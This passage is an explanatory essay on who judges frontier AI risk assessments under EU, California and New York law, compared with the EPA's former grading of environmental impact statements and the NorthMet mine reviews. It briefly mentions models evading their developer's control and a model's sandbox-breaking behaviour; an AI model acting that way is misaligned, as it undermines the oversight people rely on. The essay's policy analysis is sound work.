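# Who judges whether a frontier AI risk assessment is adequate: regulators, auditors or the developers themselves

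## What is being judged, and who could judge it

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Before releasing a new one, its developer tests whether it could do severe harm, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or by carrying out a cyberattack without human supervision. The developer then writes up what it found and why it considers the model safe enough to release. For years companies did this voluntarily and in whatever form they chose. In the findings of its 2025 law on frontier AI, California's legislature said that not every developer's reporting was "consistent and sufficient" (AGORA's copy of the statute, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

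The European Union, California and New York now all have laws that require the biggest developers to assess these risks. The laws are similar in what they require a developer to write, but they differ on who, if anyone, decides whether the assessment is adequate.

### Whom the laws cover

The EU AI Act sets duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, and stricter ones, including risk assessment, for models that pose "systemic risk". Under Article 51 of the Act's 2024 text, a model is presumed to pose such risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these providers, gained its enforcement powers over them on 2 August 2026, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq.

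California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). It applies to every "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. The heavier duties, such as reporting on catastrophic risk, apply only to a "large frontier developer", whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

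The bill text of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, published by the New York State Senate, repeats those definitions almost word for word and applies them to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. The governor signed the act on 19 December 2025 and a replacement text on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The State Senate's official page for the statute, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), gives 1 January 2027 as the effective date, so in December 2026 developers are still preparing for it.

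Because the thresholds differ, a start-up that had used 3 × 10^26 operations on a model but had hardly any sales would have to produce a risk assessment under the European rules if it offered the model in Europe. California would require only a page of basic facts, such as the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses.

### The documents

A risk assessment is the developer's written analysis of the severe harms a model could cause and whether its safeguards are enough. Both state laws define "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or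 theft without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

The assessment relies on the developer's safety framework, a standing document that describes how the developer assesses and limits severe risks across all its models. The framework names the capabilities that worry the developer and sets thresholds, the levels of capability at which a model needs stronger protection. SB 53 uses the term "frontier AI framework" and lists ten topics that the document must cover.

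The model report covers a single model, and the developer files or publishes it around the time of release. The state laws call it a "transparency report". Companies tend to call theirs a system card or model card, and both states accept such a card as long as it contains the required information. A large frontier developer must include summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and whatever else it did to follow its framework. The full assessment, with the underlying test results, can stay inside the company, so outsiders usually have to judge it from the summary.

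### One assessment, from threat to conclusion

In November 2026 Anthropic released a new model in two versions, Claude Fable 5.2 for general use and Claude Mythos 5.2, which has looser safeguards and is mainly for organizations that apply for access. The biology part of the model's system card is a fairly typical example of a frontier AI risk assessment.

The threat is that someone uses the model to build a biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic has two thresholds for this, which it explained two months earlier in its *System Card* (2026) for a previous model, Claude Opus 5.5. CB-1 covers capabilities related to synthesizing non-novel weapons, and CB-2 covers those related to novel ones. Opus 5.5 already counted as CB-1, so the open question for its successor was whether it reached CB-2.

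To test this, Anthropic had teams of people, including bacteriophage specialists, work with the model on two research scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. Graders then scored the teams' reports. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the results at length from the card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Thirteen of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 of the 16 in the rare-earth scenario said that they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. The graders thought that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model repeatedly overrated how new its ideas were and misjudged which technical details mattered.

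Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached CB-2 but kept a safeguard in place. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes how Fable 5.2 runs behind classifiers, automatic filters that block most biology research requests and pass them to an older model.

### Three ways to check it

The least demanding way to judge whether this assessment is adequate is a completeness check, which means confirming that every required document and topic is there. With California's list, this takes an afternoon. The biology assessment passes because it was done, it has results, and outside evaluators (the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and the nonprofit METR) tested the underlying model before release.

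A consistency check tests whether the developer did what its own documents say. Anthropic's framework has a threshold for novel weapons, and the company ran tests aimed at it, recorded a finding and kept its biology filters on the version for general use. On the public record the assessment passes this check too, but a careful judge would also want internal records to see whether the tests ran as Anthropic described and whether the live product's filters match those in the card.

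The first difficult check is soundness, or whether the evidence and reasoning support the conclusion about risk. Anthropic decided that the numbers were too low for CB-2, but Mowshowitz points out that it is unclear what number would have been high enough. If a feasibility score of 3 out of 10 is reassuring, it is unclear whether 5 would be too. The graders' estimate of the work the model replaced nearly doubled in about seven weeks, and it is hard to see what further rise would have changed the verdict. The teams also reported significant operational problems, which Anthropic attributed at least partly to the software around the model, so a team with better tools might have scored higher. Anthropic also recorded about 40% fewer biology blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 while maintaining that the safeguards were as robust as before. That may well be true, since a better filter stops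 fewer harmless requests, but test data are needed to confirm it.

A judge could reasonably send the assessment back on those grounds, but that would not show that the model is dangerous. A soundness check tests only the argument, and a weak argument can still have a true conclusion. Mowshowitz himself agrees with the decision on CB-2 and thinks there is only a small chance that so modest an improvement crossed the threshold.

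The same card covers another of Anthropic's thresholds, which concerns AI research. One way to cross it is for AI to double the pace of the company's own progress. Anthropic estimated a speed-up of 1.88× with Mythos 5.2, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62× to 2.28×. When it repeated the statistical fit 100 times, 32 of the results were 2× or more. It still concluded that the model was below the threshold. The assessment has all the required parts, including error bars, but about a third of the company's own re-runs contradict its conclusion.

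Mowshowitz argues that this assessment also fails on consistency, because Anthropic's policy applies the threshold to acceleration that the company "observe[s] or expect[s]", and Anthropic plainly expects it. By his account, Anthropic acknowledged that it had met the threshold the day after the release, in an update to its S-1, the filing a company makes before selling shares to the public. It based that on what it expects from future models, not on anything it had observed in current ones. The line between the two checks can therefore depend on how a developer words its own framework, and a vaguer framework is easier to comply with.

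### Who could do the checking

The developer always judges its own work before anyone else sees it. If the law requires nothing further, the developer self-certifies, meaning it declares its assessment adequate and no outside body has to agree. SB 53 comes close to this. Its list of what a framework must describe includes the word "adequacy", but there the word refers to the developer's own review of its safeguards before it deploys a model. An analysis by the California State Assembly noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". The argument for letting the developer judge is that it knows the model far better than anyone else, but it also has an obvious conflict of interest because it earns money from the release.

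An auditor paid by the developer provides a second opinion and, under a good contract, has access to internal records, but it also has an incentive to keep the developer as a client. According to The Paypers, Illinois will require independent audits of safety compliance from the start of 2027. That description sounds more like a consistency check than a soundness check. Developers also invite outside reviewers on terms they negotiate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out of such an arrangement, which gave Anthropic the right to redact non-public information before publication.

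Regulators can compel developers to give them access. The AI Office can demand documents from a provider and, if those are not enough, evaluate the model itself. New York's new office for the RAISE Act, known as DIGIT, will receive filings from developers. But government offices may not be able to hire people who can tell a good capability test from a bad one. A regulator that declares an assessment sound also takes on some of the blame if the model later does harm, so it has a reason to check only whether the assessment is complete.

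The public, here mostly researchers, journalists, competitors and bloggers, can also judge. Mowshowitz's objections, for example, are about soundness and cost taxpayers nothing. But the public works with what developers choose to release, and both state laws let developers redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) notes that information about the technology and its risks has come primarily from the companies themselves.

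A court judges only when someone sues, and usually after the fact. Lawsuits have been an important route in US environmental law, where citizens can challenge an environmental impact statement, the detailed analysis that a federal agency must write before a major action with significant environmental effects. In *Sierra Club v. Morton* (1974), the plaintiffs asked the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado to stop officials from granting further rights of way for a project until they had complied with that duty, and to make the Environmental Protection Agency publish its criticism of the statement as a formal finding. Members of the public cannot sue under the RAISE Act, which creates no private right of action, according to the National Law Review. In both states, the attorney general sues over a breach.

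The remaining candidate is a separate expert agency, a public body whose job is to review assessments but which neither writes them nor decides on the release. The UK AI Security Institute does part of this work when it tests models before launch. The Paypers reports that New York is setting up a similar center at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help DIGIT review developers' safety frameworks. Such an agency has less reason than an auditor to please the developer, but the developer may be free to ignore it.

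The EPA is the best-documented example of that last kind of judge, which makes its review of environmental impact statements a useful benchmark for the AI laws. The federal agency that proposes or permits a project writes its impact statement, so the author of the analysis is usually the body that wants the project to go ahead. A developer assessing its own model is in much the same position. Section 309 of the Clean Air Act, which the EPA has called an "unusual provision", requires the EPA to review other agencies' drafts and make its reviews public. For decades the EPA also graded the drafts, with a letter for the project's environmental impact and a number for the adequacy of the statement, according to EPA's *Environmental Impact Statement Rating System Criteria*. The worst number, a 3, went to a draft that "does not adequately assess the potentially significant environmental impacts",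 as quoted by the Bureau of Land Management. That is close to a soundness check on a fixed scale, and none of the three AI laws provides for a public grade of that kind. The comparison is limited because the EPA was reviewing other federal agencies, which have no competitors to hide their methods from, and because AI models can be replaced much faster than highways. Claude Opus 5.5 had a successor after seven weeks.

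## How the EPA reviewed and rated environmental impact statements

Two federal laws divide the work between the agency proposing an action and the EPA. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA) requires the proposing agency to write an impact statement, after first consulting other agencies with relevant expertise. The action may be the government's own project or a permit for a private company's project. In both cases, the agency in charge, called the lead agency, is responsible for the statement.

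Section 309 of the Clean Air Act, which dates from 1970, makes the EPA the reviewer. Subsection (a) covers other agencies' proposed legislation and regulations, and their major actions, when these relate to the EPA's own responsibilities. According to the EPA's *Policy and Procedures for the Review of Major Federal Actions* (2023), if the EPA Administrator finds a proposal "unsatisfactory from the standpoint of public health, welfare, or environmental quality", subsection (b) requires the agency to publish that finding and refer the matter to the White House Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ).

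Section 309 requires the EPA to comment publicly but gives it no veto, so a lead agency can go ahead despite the comments.

EPA's grades came from its 1984 manual, *Policy and Procedures for the Review of Federal Actions Impacting the Environment*, not from Section 309. The manual stayed in force until 2023, although the agency stopped giving grades in 2018.

### Filing and reviewers

A review began when the lead agency filed a draft statement with the EPA, which kept the official record of all such statements. Every Friday the EPA listed the previous week's filings in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. The EPA normally had 45 days from that notice to comment on a draft. The manual discouraged extensions and normally capped them at 15 days.

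The EPA's manual told staff to raise problems while the lead agency was still planning its environmental impact statement. The EPA could also join as a "cooperating agency" and supply data, do some of the analysis or even draft parts of the statement, which could leave it reviewing its own work. The manual's only safeguard against this was to require staff to state in writing, when the EPA joined, that it would still review every draft independently.

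The regional office that covered the project's location usually led the review. Headquarters took over for regulations, national policy and highly controversial cases. A coordinator appointed a principal reviewer, who chose specialists from other EPA offices, collected their comments and wrote the letter to the lead agency. A principal reviewer who disagreed with a specialist had to try to resolve the disagreement with them, and needed their agreement to any substantive change. The specialist's original comment stayed on file with a note of how it was handled.

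### The rating grid

In each comment letter on a draft statement, the EPA graded the project's impact with letters and the adequacy of the document with a number.

| Grade | What the EPA had found | What it wanted from the lead agency |
|---|---|---|
| LO, Lack of Objections | No impact that calls for a substantive change | Nothing, or minor improvements |
| EC, Environmental Concerns | Impacts that the agency should avoid to protect the environment fully | Possibly a change to the preferred option, or measures to reduce the damage |
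| EO, Environmental Objections | Significant impacts that the agency should avoid to protect the environment adequately | Possibly substantial changes or a different option, including not going ahead |
| EU, Environmentally Unsatisfactory | Impacts so serious that the action must not go ahead as proposed | Correction by the final statement, failing which EPA staff would recommend referral to the CEQ |
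| 1, Adequate | The draft sets out the impacts of the preferred option and of the reasonable alternatives | No new analysis, perhaps clearer wording |
| 2, Insufficient Information | The draft has too little information for a full assessment, or omits a better option similar to those it studied | The missing material, in the final statement |
| 3, Inadequate | The draft does not properly assess potentially significant impacts, or omits a reasonable option unlike any it studied | A revised or supplemental draft, open to public comment |

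The grades did not bind the lead agency. The manual could bind only the EPA's own staff, who had to follow up a grade of EC (environmental concerns) with a phone call and anything worse with a meeting.

The EPA could object to a project (EO) if, for example, it might break a national environmental standard or would set a precedent for later projects that together could do significant damage. An EU rating required one of the grounds for EO and also either a substantial or long-lasting breach of a standard, unusually severe, lasting or widespread damage where no standard applied, or a threat of national importance. The manual was inconsistent about how firm an objection was. Its instructions to staff said EO covered impacts that the lead agency "should" avoid, while its summary for lead agencies said "must".

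Ratings of 2 and 3 differed mainly in what had to happen next. After a 2, the lead agency could add the missing analysis directly to the final statement. A 3 meant that so much was missing that the public ought to see the new analysis in draft form.

The letters rated the project's environmental impact, and the number rated the adequacy of the statement. A thorough and honest statement about a project that would poison a river would get EU-1, while a thin statement about a fairly harmless project might get EC-2. For an AI risk assessment, the letters would rate the danger of releasing the model, and the number would rate the developer's case for releasing it. Mowshowitz's objections to Anthropic's finding on novel biological weapons concerned only the developer's case, since he agreed with the decision.

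The EPA's public list has ten grades. LO stood alone, EC could be paired with a 1 or a 2, EO and EU could be paired with any of the three numbers, and a 3 could stand without letters. There was no LO-3 or EC-3, presumably because a 3 meant that potentially significant impacts remained unassessed, and rating such a project as mostly acceptable would have been inconsistent. The EPA could use a 3 alone to reject a document without judging the project itself.

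The two parts were not fully independent, though. When a draft was too thin to show what a project would do, reviewers could use other documents or site surveys to choose the letters, as long as they named their source. A lead agency therefore could not avoid an EU rating by leaving unfavorable information out of the draft. Under the manual, the review was mainly about the project's impacts, and reviewers considered the document's adequacy only as far as that purpose required.

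### Severe findings, talks and referral

A regional official could sign a letter with a mild grade, but an assistant administrator at headquarters had to clear any letter with an EU or a 3. The region had to send headquarters the draft at least five working days before the deadline. The EPA sent a copy to the CEQ and notified the lead agency's headquarters. This probably made the harshest grades more consistent across regions, but it also gave a political appointee the final decision on them.

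Staff warned the lead agency before such a letter went out, and for an EU or a 3 they had to try to meet with the agency in person. The meeting let them check whether the EPA had misread the project. The grade was "not subject to negotiation", and reviewers could change it only if they found such a mistake. They could add a sentence to the letter about any new steps the lead agency was taking. After the lead agency received the original letter, the EPA published a notice with the grade and a summary of its comments.

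After a rating of EO (environmental objections), EU (environmentally unsatisfactory) or 3 (inadequate), the EPA also had to open talks with the agency that wrote the statement about fixing the problems. The talks moved up through the management of both agencies until they had resolved the EPA's concerns or, in the manual's words, "further negotiations are pointless". For an EU or a 3, EPA staff also had to keep a file ready in case the agency referred the matter to the Council on Environmental Quality.

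The lead agency then published its final statement, and the EPA had 30 days to respond. The EPA checked every final statement against its earlier comments, but it only had to do a detailed review, with written comments, if the draft had received an EO, EU or 3. It also graded final statements, but only in its internal database. The public letter explained the EPA's view without a grade, so people had to read it closely to learn whether a bad draft had become a good final statement. At this stage the EPA generally commented on the project rather than the quality of the document. The main exception was when a lead agency received a 3 and published a final statement without first issuing a new draft. The EPA then judged that statement by the criteria for drafts and either considered referral or asked for a supplement.

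The EPA's last resort was to refer a project to the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), and only the Administrator could sign a referral. The EPA had 25 days from the notice of the final statement to make one, and only the lead agency could extend the deadline. By day five, staff had to decide provisionally whether the project met the standard for an "environmentally unsatisfactory" (EU) rating. By day ten, they had to brief senior officials and propose a letter asking the lead agency for a meeting and an extension. The finished package, which separated agreed facts from disputed ones, had to reach headquarters a week before the deadline. In the cover letter, the Administrator would ask the lead agency to take no action until the CEQ had dealt with the matter.

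Referral to the CEQ was the strongest step available to the EPA, and it required unsatisfactory environmental impacts. An inadequate final statement could start the process, but the manual's criteria for referral were the same as those for an EU (environmentally unsatisfactory) rating, so the EPA could not refer a case only because the statement was poor. If the statement was inadequate but the project was tolerable, the EPA could only ask for a better statement and publish the request.

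### NorthMet, 2010: EU-3

The review of the NorthMet mine in Minnesota went through most of these steps. PolyMet, a mining company, wanted to dig the first copper and nickel mine on the Mesabi Iron Range, inside the Superior National Forest. The company would take about 228 million tons of ore from open pits over some 20 years and process it at an old steel company site eight miles away. The waste would go into that site's existing tailings basin, a large pond for the ground-up rock left after processing. The rock contains sulfides, which produce acid when they meet air and water, and the acid washes metals out of the rock.

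PolyMet needed a permit from the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers to fill wetlands, so the Corps became the federal lead agency. It wrote the environmental impact statement with the Minnesota Department of Natural Resources (DNR), which had to produce one under state law. The EPA was therefore reviewing a document written by government agencies rather than by the company that wanted the mine. A frontier AI developer, by contrast, writes the risk assessment for a model it wants to release.

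The lead agencies released the draft in November 2009 and took comments until 3 February 2010. Fifteen days later the EPA (2010) sent the Corps a letter that rated the proposed mine and both of the draft's alternative designs EU-3.

The EPA based the EU half of the grade on harm to water and wetlands. The agency concluded that the mine would violate water quality standards during operation and long after closure, because of runoff from acid-forming rock and wastewater escaping from the tailings basin. The mine would also fill about 1,000 acres of wetlands and indirectly affect about 500 more, and the plan did not fully compensate for that damage.

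The EPA gave the draft a 3 because of gaps in its evidence. The draft's description of shallow groundwater at the mine site relied on three wells, sampled once a year in 2005, 2006 and 2009. The lead agencies assumed that covers, compaction and similar measures would completely keep air away from the waste rock, although some of them were unproven. They used river flow data from 1942 to 1964 to describe current conditions in one of the two main rivers. They had no recent engineering study of whether the old tailings basin, which was already leaking, could hold the new waste, and they planned to do one during permitting. They also left out financial assurance, the money that a mining company sets aside for cleanup. The EPA wanted that information because water treatment would have to continue long after the mine stopped earning money.

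The letter is a good example of a soundness check, partly because the EPA found many of the faults by reading. It quoted the draft's own caveat that the groundwater model "was not developed to accurately predict" how far the water table would fall, and pointed out that the lead agencies had used the model to work out how that fall would affect a river. It also noted that the Minnesota DNR, a co-author, had said in the draft that the site did not fit the model's assumptions. A careful outsider could have made those points from the draft alone. Other points depended on the technical reports behind the draft, which showed, for instance, that the tests of the waste rock had left out one rock layer, and that an experiment supporting long-term claims about the tailings had lasted about 35 weeks.

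The EPA followed each criticism with a recommendation. On the waste rock, for example, it asked the lead agencies to model acid drainage with the covers working to varying degrees, rather than assume they would work perfectly.

The EPA's letter explained the number in wording close to the manual's definition of a 2, but its request for a revised or supplemental draft that the public could comment on fits a 3. So even the EPA did not always distinguish the two ratings in writing, and in practice a request for a new draft was the clearest sign of a 3.

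The EPA also warned that the matter might be a candidate for referral to the CEQ. Separately from Section 309, it had a say in the Corps's wetlands permit under the Clean Water Act, and it wrote that it would not support the permit if the mine as described could not meet water quality standards. This leverage probably gave its grade more weight than one from a reviewer that could only publish an opinion.

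PolyMet and the state both disputed the EPA's criticism. In a press release of 4 March 2010, PolyMet claimed that the EPA seemed to have graded the proposed mine without considering the alternatives. An EPA official replied that every alternative had received the same grade, and PolyMet apologized, according to WTIP's *EPA challenges Polymet statement*. An official at the Minnesota DNR made a better argument. MPR News' *EPA says PolyMet mine report is 'inadequate'* (2010) reported that he attributed the criticism partly to a difference between the state and federal systems, because the federal one called for nearly enough detail in the statement to decide on a permit. That difference would explain why the state thought the study of the tailings basin could wait, but it does not justify relying on three wells.

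### NorthMet, 2014: EC-2

In mid-2010, the lead agencies decided to write a supplemental draft that would replace the 2009 draft and respond to the concerns of the EPA and others about water and wetlands (Federal Register, *Superior National Forest, Minnesota*, 2010). The Forest Service joined as a third lead agency because it owned the land and planned to swap it with PolyMet. The agencies expected to publish the new draft in summer 2011 but released it in November 2013.

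Minnesota DNR's *Supplemental Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (2013) reports that, in the meantime, the agencies set up working groups on wetlands, air, water and the stability of structures such as the tailings basin, with four subgroups for water. Regulators, cooperating agencies and PolyMet took part to varying degrees. The groups discussed methods and the criteria for judging results, which led to work plans for the data the agencies needed. The agencies also drew up an improved design, which PolyMet adopted as its own proposal in October 2011. They then modeled the effects again.

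It is hard to say how much of this the EPA's grade caused. PolyMet had started changing its mine plan in January 2010, before the letter, and state officials issued new advice that June on protecting wild rice from sulfate. The land swap needed a statement anyway. But one of the three reasons the Minnesota DNR gave for the supplemental draft was that the 2009 draft had omitted some analyses or not done them sufficiently, which is close to the EPA's definition of a 3.

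The EPA's role had also changed in June 2011, when it agreed to become a cooperating agency. In August 2013 the EPA (2013) commented on a preliminary version of the new draft, after talks had already covered all its questions. The lead agencies had asked for the comments in writing to bring the remaining issues "to closure".

On 13 March 2014 the EPA (2014) gave the supplemental draft an EC-2. It praised "extensive improvements" to the project and to the clarity and completeness of the review, and it listed the points that the agencies had settled since the preliminary version, including financial assurance, groundwater flow calculations and wetland mitigation rates. It still had 37 comments. Most of them asked for changes that would make the final statement more complete or easier to understand, but a few were about soundness:

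- The model's high-end projection for arsenic in Colby Lake, a source of drinking water, was 0.70 micrograms per liter. The average that people had actually measured there was between 0.78 and 1.4. An analysis by the tribes working on the statement had already pointed to a similar mismatch.
- The agencies had left mercury out of their main water model for lack of data, but still said that the mine would have to meet the mercury criteria. The EPA could not see how anyone would check that, and suggested another model.
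- They had excluded "outlier" data from the model without explaining why in enough detail.
- Except for losses from breaking wetlands up into smaller pieces, they had not put numbers on the indirect damage to wetlands, which was also a complaint in 2010.

The 3 became a 2 because the agencies had done much of the missing analysis. The EU became an EC, skipping EO, largely because the plan for the mine had changed. PolyMet now planned to contain the seepage from the old tailings basin, for instance, which the EPA called a significant overall improvement. The model still predicted too much aluminum and lead in places on four streams, but the EPA now thought the agencies could avoid or reduce the remaining damage.

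The EPA had been a cooperating agency for nearly three years, so it was arguably grading work it had helped to shape. The letters don't show whether this softened the grade. The arsenic comment suggests that the reviewers were still checking the numbers, and the containment system is a physical change that does not depend on anyone's goodwill. But in 2014 the EPA accepted that some questions could wait for permitting, as the state had wanted in 2010.

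In line with the manual, the EPA did not publicly grade the final statement. According to Star Tribune's *EPA calls PolyMet environmental review adequate, for now* (2015), the EPA said in December 2015 that the lead agencies had adequately addressed its comments on the earlier drafts, and that others could deal later with its remaining concerns, including the direction of groundwater flow. The state declared the statement adequate on 3 March 2016, just over six years after the EU-3 rating.

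The company, now called NewRange, has since proposed a different design, according to Minnesota DNR's *NorthMet Mining and Land Exchange Environmental Review*. The new design would put the tailings into a pit on former mine land nearby instead of the old basin. The EPA's objections in 2010 had included the basin's leaks and untested stability.

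## What the EPA's ratings achieved and why they ended

The EU-3 grade that the NorthMet mine got in 2010 was unusual. By the time the rating system ended, nearly every draft got one of the two mildest letter grades, although the EPA often wanted more information from the lead agency.

### How the grades were spread

The last figures, for 2018, come from the *2018 Annual NEPA Report*, which Nicholson (2019) compiled for the National Association of Environmental Professionals. Federal agencies published 176 drafts that year, and the EPA graded 96 of them. Some of the others went ungraded because the EPA stopped giving grades after October.

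Fifty of the 96 drafts got LO (lack of objections) and 43 got EC (environmental concerns). One got EO (environmental objections), and none got EU (environmentally unsatisfactory). For the other two, the EPA gave some alternatives an LO and others an EC. In 2017, 59% had received LO and 39% EC. There were only 257 statements (drafts and finals together) that year, compared with 381 in 2015, so a few projects could have shifted the percentages.

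In 2018, 56 of the 96 drafts, or 58%, were adequate, counting LO drafts without a number as adequate, as a footnote in Nicholson's report explains. Only 46 drafts had an adequacy number. Of those, 87% got a 2 (insufficient information), 13% got a 1 (adequate), and none got a 3 (inadequate). Under the EPA's list of permitted grades, an LO came without a number, so these 46 appear to be the drafts where the EPA had at least some concern about the project, namely the 43 ECs, the one EO and the two split grades. Looking only at the numbered drafts would therefore greatly understate how often federal agencies wrote an adequate statement.

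Neither 13% nor 58% is a good measure of how well agencies wrote these documents. The 13% leaves out the drafts that worried the EPA least, and the 58% rests on the assumption that a draft was sound if its project seemed harmless. The EPA's reviewers read a draft mainly to understand the project, so they had little reason to press for better evidence once they had no objection to the project.

Tzoumis and Finegold (2000), in *Looking at the quality of draft environmental impact statements over time*, found that drafts' ratings fell over the years and that the top rating became harder to get on both scales. Tzoumis (2007), in *Comparing the quality of draft environmental impact statements by agencies*, dates that decline to 1970–1997, a period that starts well before the 1984 manual. The agencies that filed the most drafts (the Forest Service, the Army Corps of Engineers and the Federal Highway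 Administration) did not perform consistently either. These findings are discouraging for anyone who hopes that grading leads agencies to write better assessments, but the grades alone don't show whether drafts got worse, reviewers became stricter or projects became more difficult. Tzoumis and Finegold also recommended that the EPA track its ratings better and publish them together, which suggests that outsiders could not easily see an agency's record.

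### Whether poor grades led to better statements

There is little evidence on what the EPA's ratings achieved. The most useful source is *The EPA's Comments Improve the Environmental Impact Statement Process* (2013), an internal audit by the EPA's Office of Inspector General. For 10 of the 218 final statements that the EPA received in 2012, the auditors read the EPA's letters on the draft and final versions and interviewed its lead reviewer and the lead agency's contact.

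They concluded that the EPA's comments had directly changed most of the ten. Staff at all eight agency offices they interviewed, two of which belonged to the Bureau of Land Management, said they had changed their final statements because of the comments. Some changes were substantial:

- For a container terminal in Los Angeles, the final statement disclosed $4.2 million for reducing health impacts in low-income and minority communities. The port also agreed to review cleaner technology every five years instead of every seven.
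- For a nuclear plant in Florida, the draft showed that pumping groundwater could harm up to about 2,090 acres of wetlands over 60 years. The final statement added an analysis of other water sources.
- One project, which the auditors did not name, switched to a process that needed less water.

But the auditors were studying the EPA's comments rather than its ratings. They recorded each draft's rating but didn't report whether drafts with bad ratings improved more than drafts with good ones, and ten statements would have been too few to show that anyway.

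The EPA measured its success by the share of significant impacts identified in drafts that lead agencies then avoided, reduced or compensated for. It reported 75% for the final statements of fiscal year 2012, against a target of 70%. EPA staff did the counting, and they counted an impact if the final statement promised to address it. They considered their involvement over after the final statement and had no system for checking whether the agency kept its promise once construction started. Three of the five regional leads whom the auditors interviewed thought the EPA should follow up on selected projects. The EPA agreed to do so as far as its budget allowed, but pointed out that it had no special authority to make lead agencies keep their commitments.

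NorthMet's rating went from EU-3 to EC-2 after the lead agencies wrote a new draft and PolyMet changed its plans, but the State Department's review of the Keystone XL oil pipeline did not improve in the same way. DeSmog, a news site that campaigns on climate change, reported in *EPA Again Slams State Department's Keystone XL Assessment as "Insufficient"* (2013) that the EPA had raised "Environmental Objections" and found the review "insufficient", about two years after doing the same with an earlier version.

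Tzoumis and Finegold studied only drafts, but the EPA probably had the data to compare each draft's grade with the grade of its final statement, because staff also graded final statements in an internal database. The comparison would show how often a 2 became a 1, or an EO became an EC, but not how much of the change was due to the grade rather than to the comments, public pressure or the threat of a lawsuit.

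### Sixteen referrals

Referrals to the White House Council on Environmental Quality, the EPA's last resort, are better recorded. CEQ (2009) lists 27 referrals between 1974 and 2001. The EPA made 16 of them, including one jointly with the Interior Department, and 12 of its 16 date from the 1970s. Only three of the EPA's listed referrals came after the 1984 manual, in 1985, 1989 and 1996. They concerned the Army Corps of Engineers' own procedures for environmental reviews, a set of water contracts in California, and an order of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, rather than ordinary construction projects.

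The CEQ's list shows how seldom the EPA used this power but not whether it worked, because the list omits the outcomes. The CEQ could mediate, hold hearings, send the agencies back to negotiate, publish recommendations or pass the dispute to the president, but it could not stop a project itself. The last case on the list, which another agency referred, was a dispute over the Oregon Inlet project in North Carolina. The CEQ held a public hearing on it within two months.

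Departments did not always follow even the CEQ's opinion. The Environmental Law Reporter (1976) described one early referral, over the sale of oil and gas leases in the northern Gulf of Alaska. In April 1974 the CEQ had rated the Gulf of Alaska the riskiest place to drill of all the areas it had studied. The Interior Department drafted a statement for the sale anyway, and the EPA referred it in December 1975.

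Referrals fell after the 1970s, but the count alone doesn't show why. The threat of referral may have been enough to make agencies change their plans, or the EPA's leaders may not have wanted to take disputes with other departments to the White House.

### The memo of October 2018

Industry groups had wanted the grades ended for years, according to the law firm Venable's *E&E News quotes Fred Wagner on the White House discontinuance* (2018). The White House had gone further, proposing in an infrastructure plan to abolish the EPA's power to review other agencies' statements.

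On 22 October 2018 Brittany Bolen, an associate administrator at the EPA and a political appointee, ended the grades by memo. Two groups of former EPA staff, the Environmental Protection Network and Save EPA, objected on 2 November in a letter to the acting administrator, *Changes to EPA's Environmental Review Rating Process* (2018). According to the letter, Bolen argued that other agencies now wrote better drafts and found the EPA's comments more helpful than its grades. She also argued that the EPA could warn of a possible referral in the wording of its letters, and that dropping the grades would address the perception that it applied them inconsistently. She thought early involvement was more important than grading.

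The former officials replied that the grades were meant to alert senior managers, who might not read the comments. In their experience, agencies cooperated early to avoid a bad grade. They also thought arguments between the regions and headquarters over grades had made reviews more consistent. They complained that the EPA had stopped grading without first consulting the public or writing guidance on what to say instead.

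The former officials argued from experience rather than data, and some of them had presumably helped run the system. But Bolen's claims needed evidence too, and the former officials asked the EPA to publish the record behind them. The Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, also sued for the records, as it announced in *Lawsuit Seeks Info on Trump Administration Eliminating Environmental Grades*. Another environmental group, NRDC, called the grades "simple, edifying and useful to the press and public" in *EPA Clouds Transparency for Environmental Impact Statements* (2018).

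Fred Wagner, the lawyer whom E&E News had quoted, said that the grades "stopped being helpful a long time ago" because the vast majority were EC, a rating that gave little information (Venable, 2018). LO was in fact more common than EC in the last two years, but his broader point still holds. In 2018, 95 of the 96 drafts got LO, EC or a mixture of them, and about 40 of the 46 adequacy numbers were a 2. Readers could tell from the grade whether the EPA had concerns, but not how serious they were or how much evidence was missing.

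The former officials cared mostly about the rare bad grade. When nearly all grades are mild, an EO or an EU gets attention, so the ratings can be useful for the worst drafts even if they give readers little information about the rest. That only works if the reviewer is willing to give bad grades. The single EO in 2018 could mean that agencies had learned to fix their problems in advance, or that the EPA had become too cautious. Public grades for AI risk assessments would be just as hard to interpret if nearly every developer got the middle mark.

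### Levels of concern, 2023

Bolen had told staff to develop guidance and training to replace the grades. The new manual came out on 26 September 2023, almost five years later. In it, the EPA set out four "level of concern" categories for drafts, and reviewers were to put standard wording for the relevant one in their letters:

- No concerns: the EPA found nothing significant for the final statement to address.
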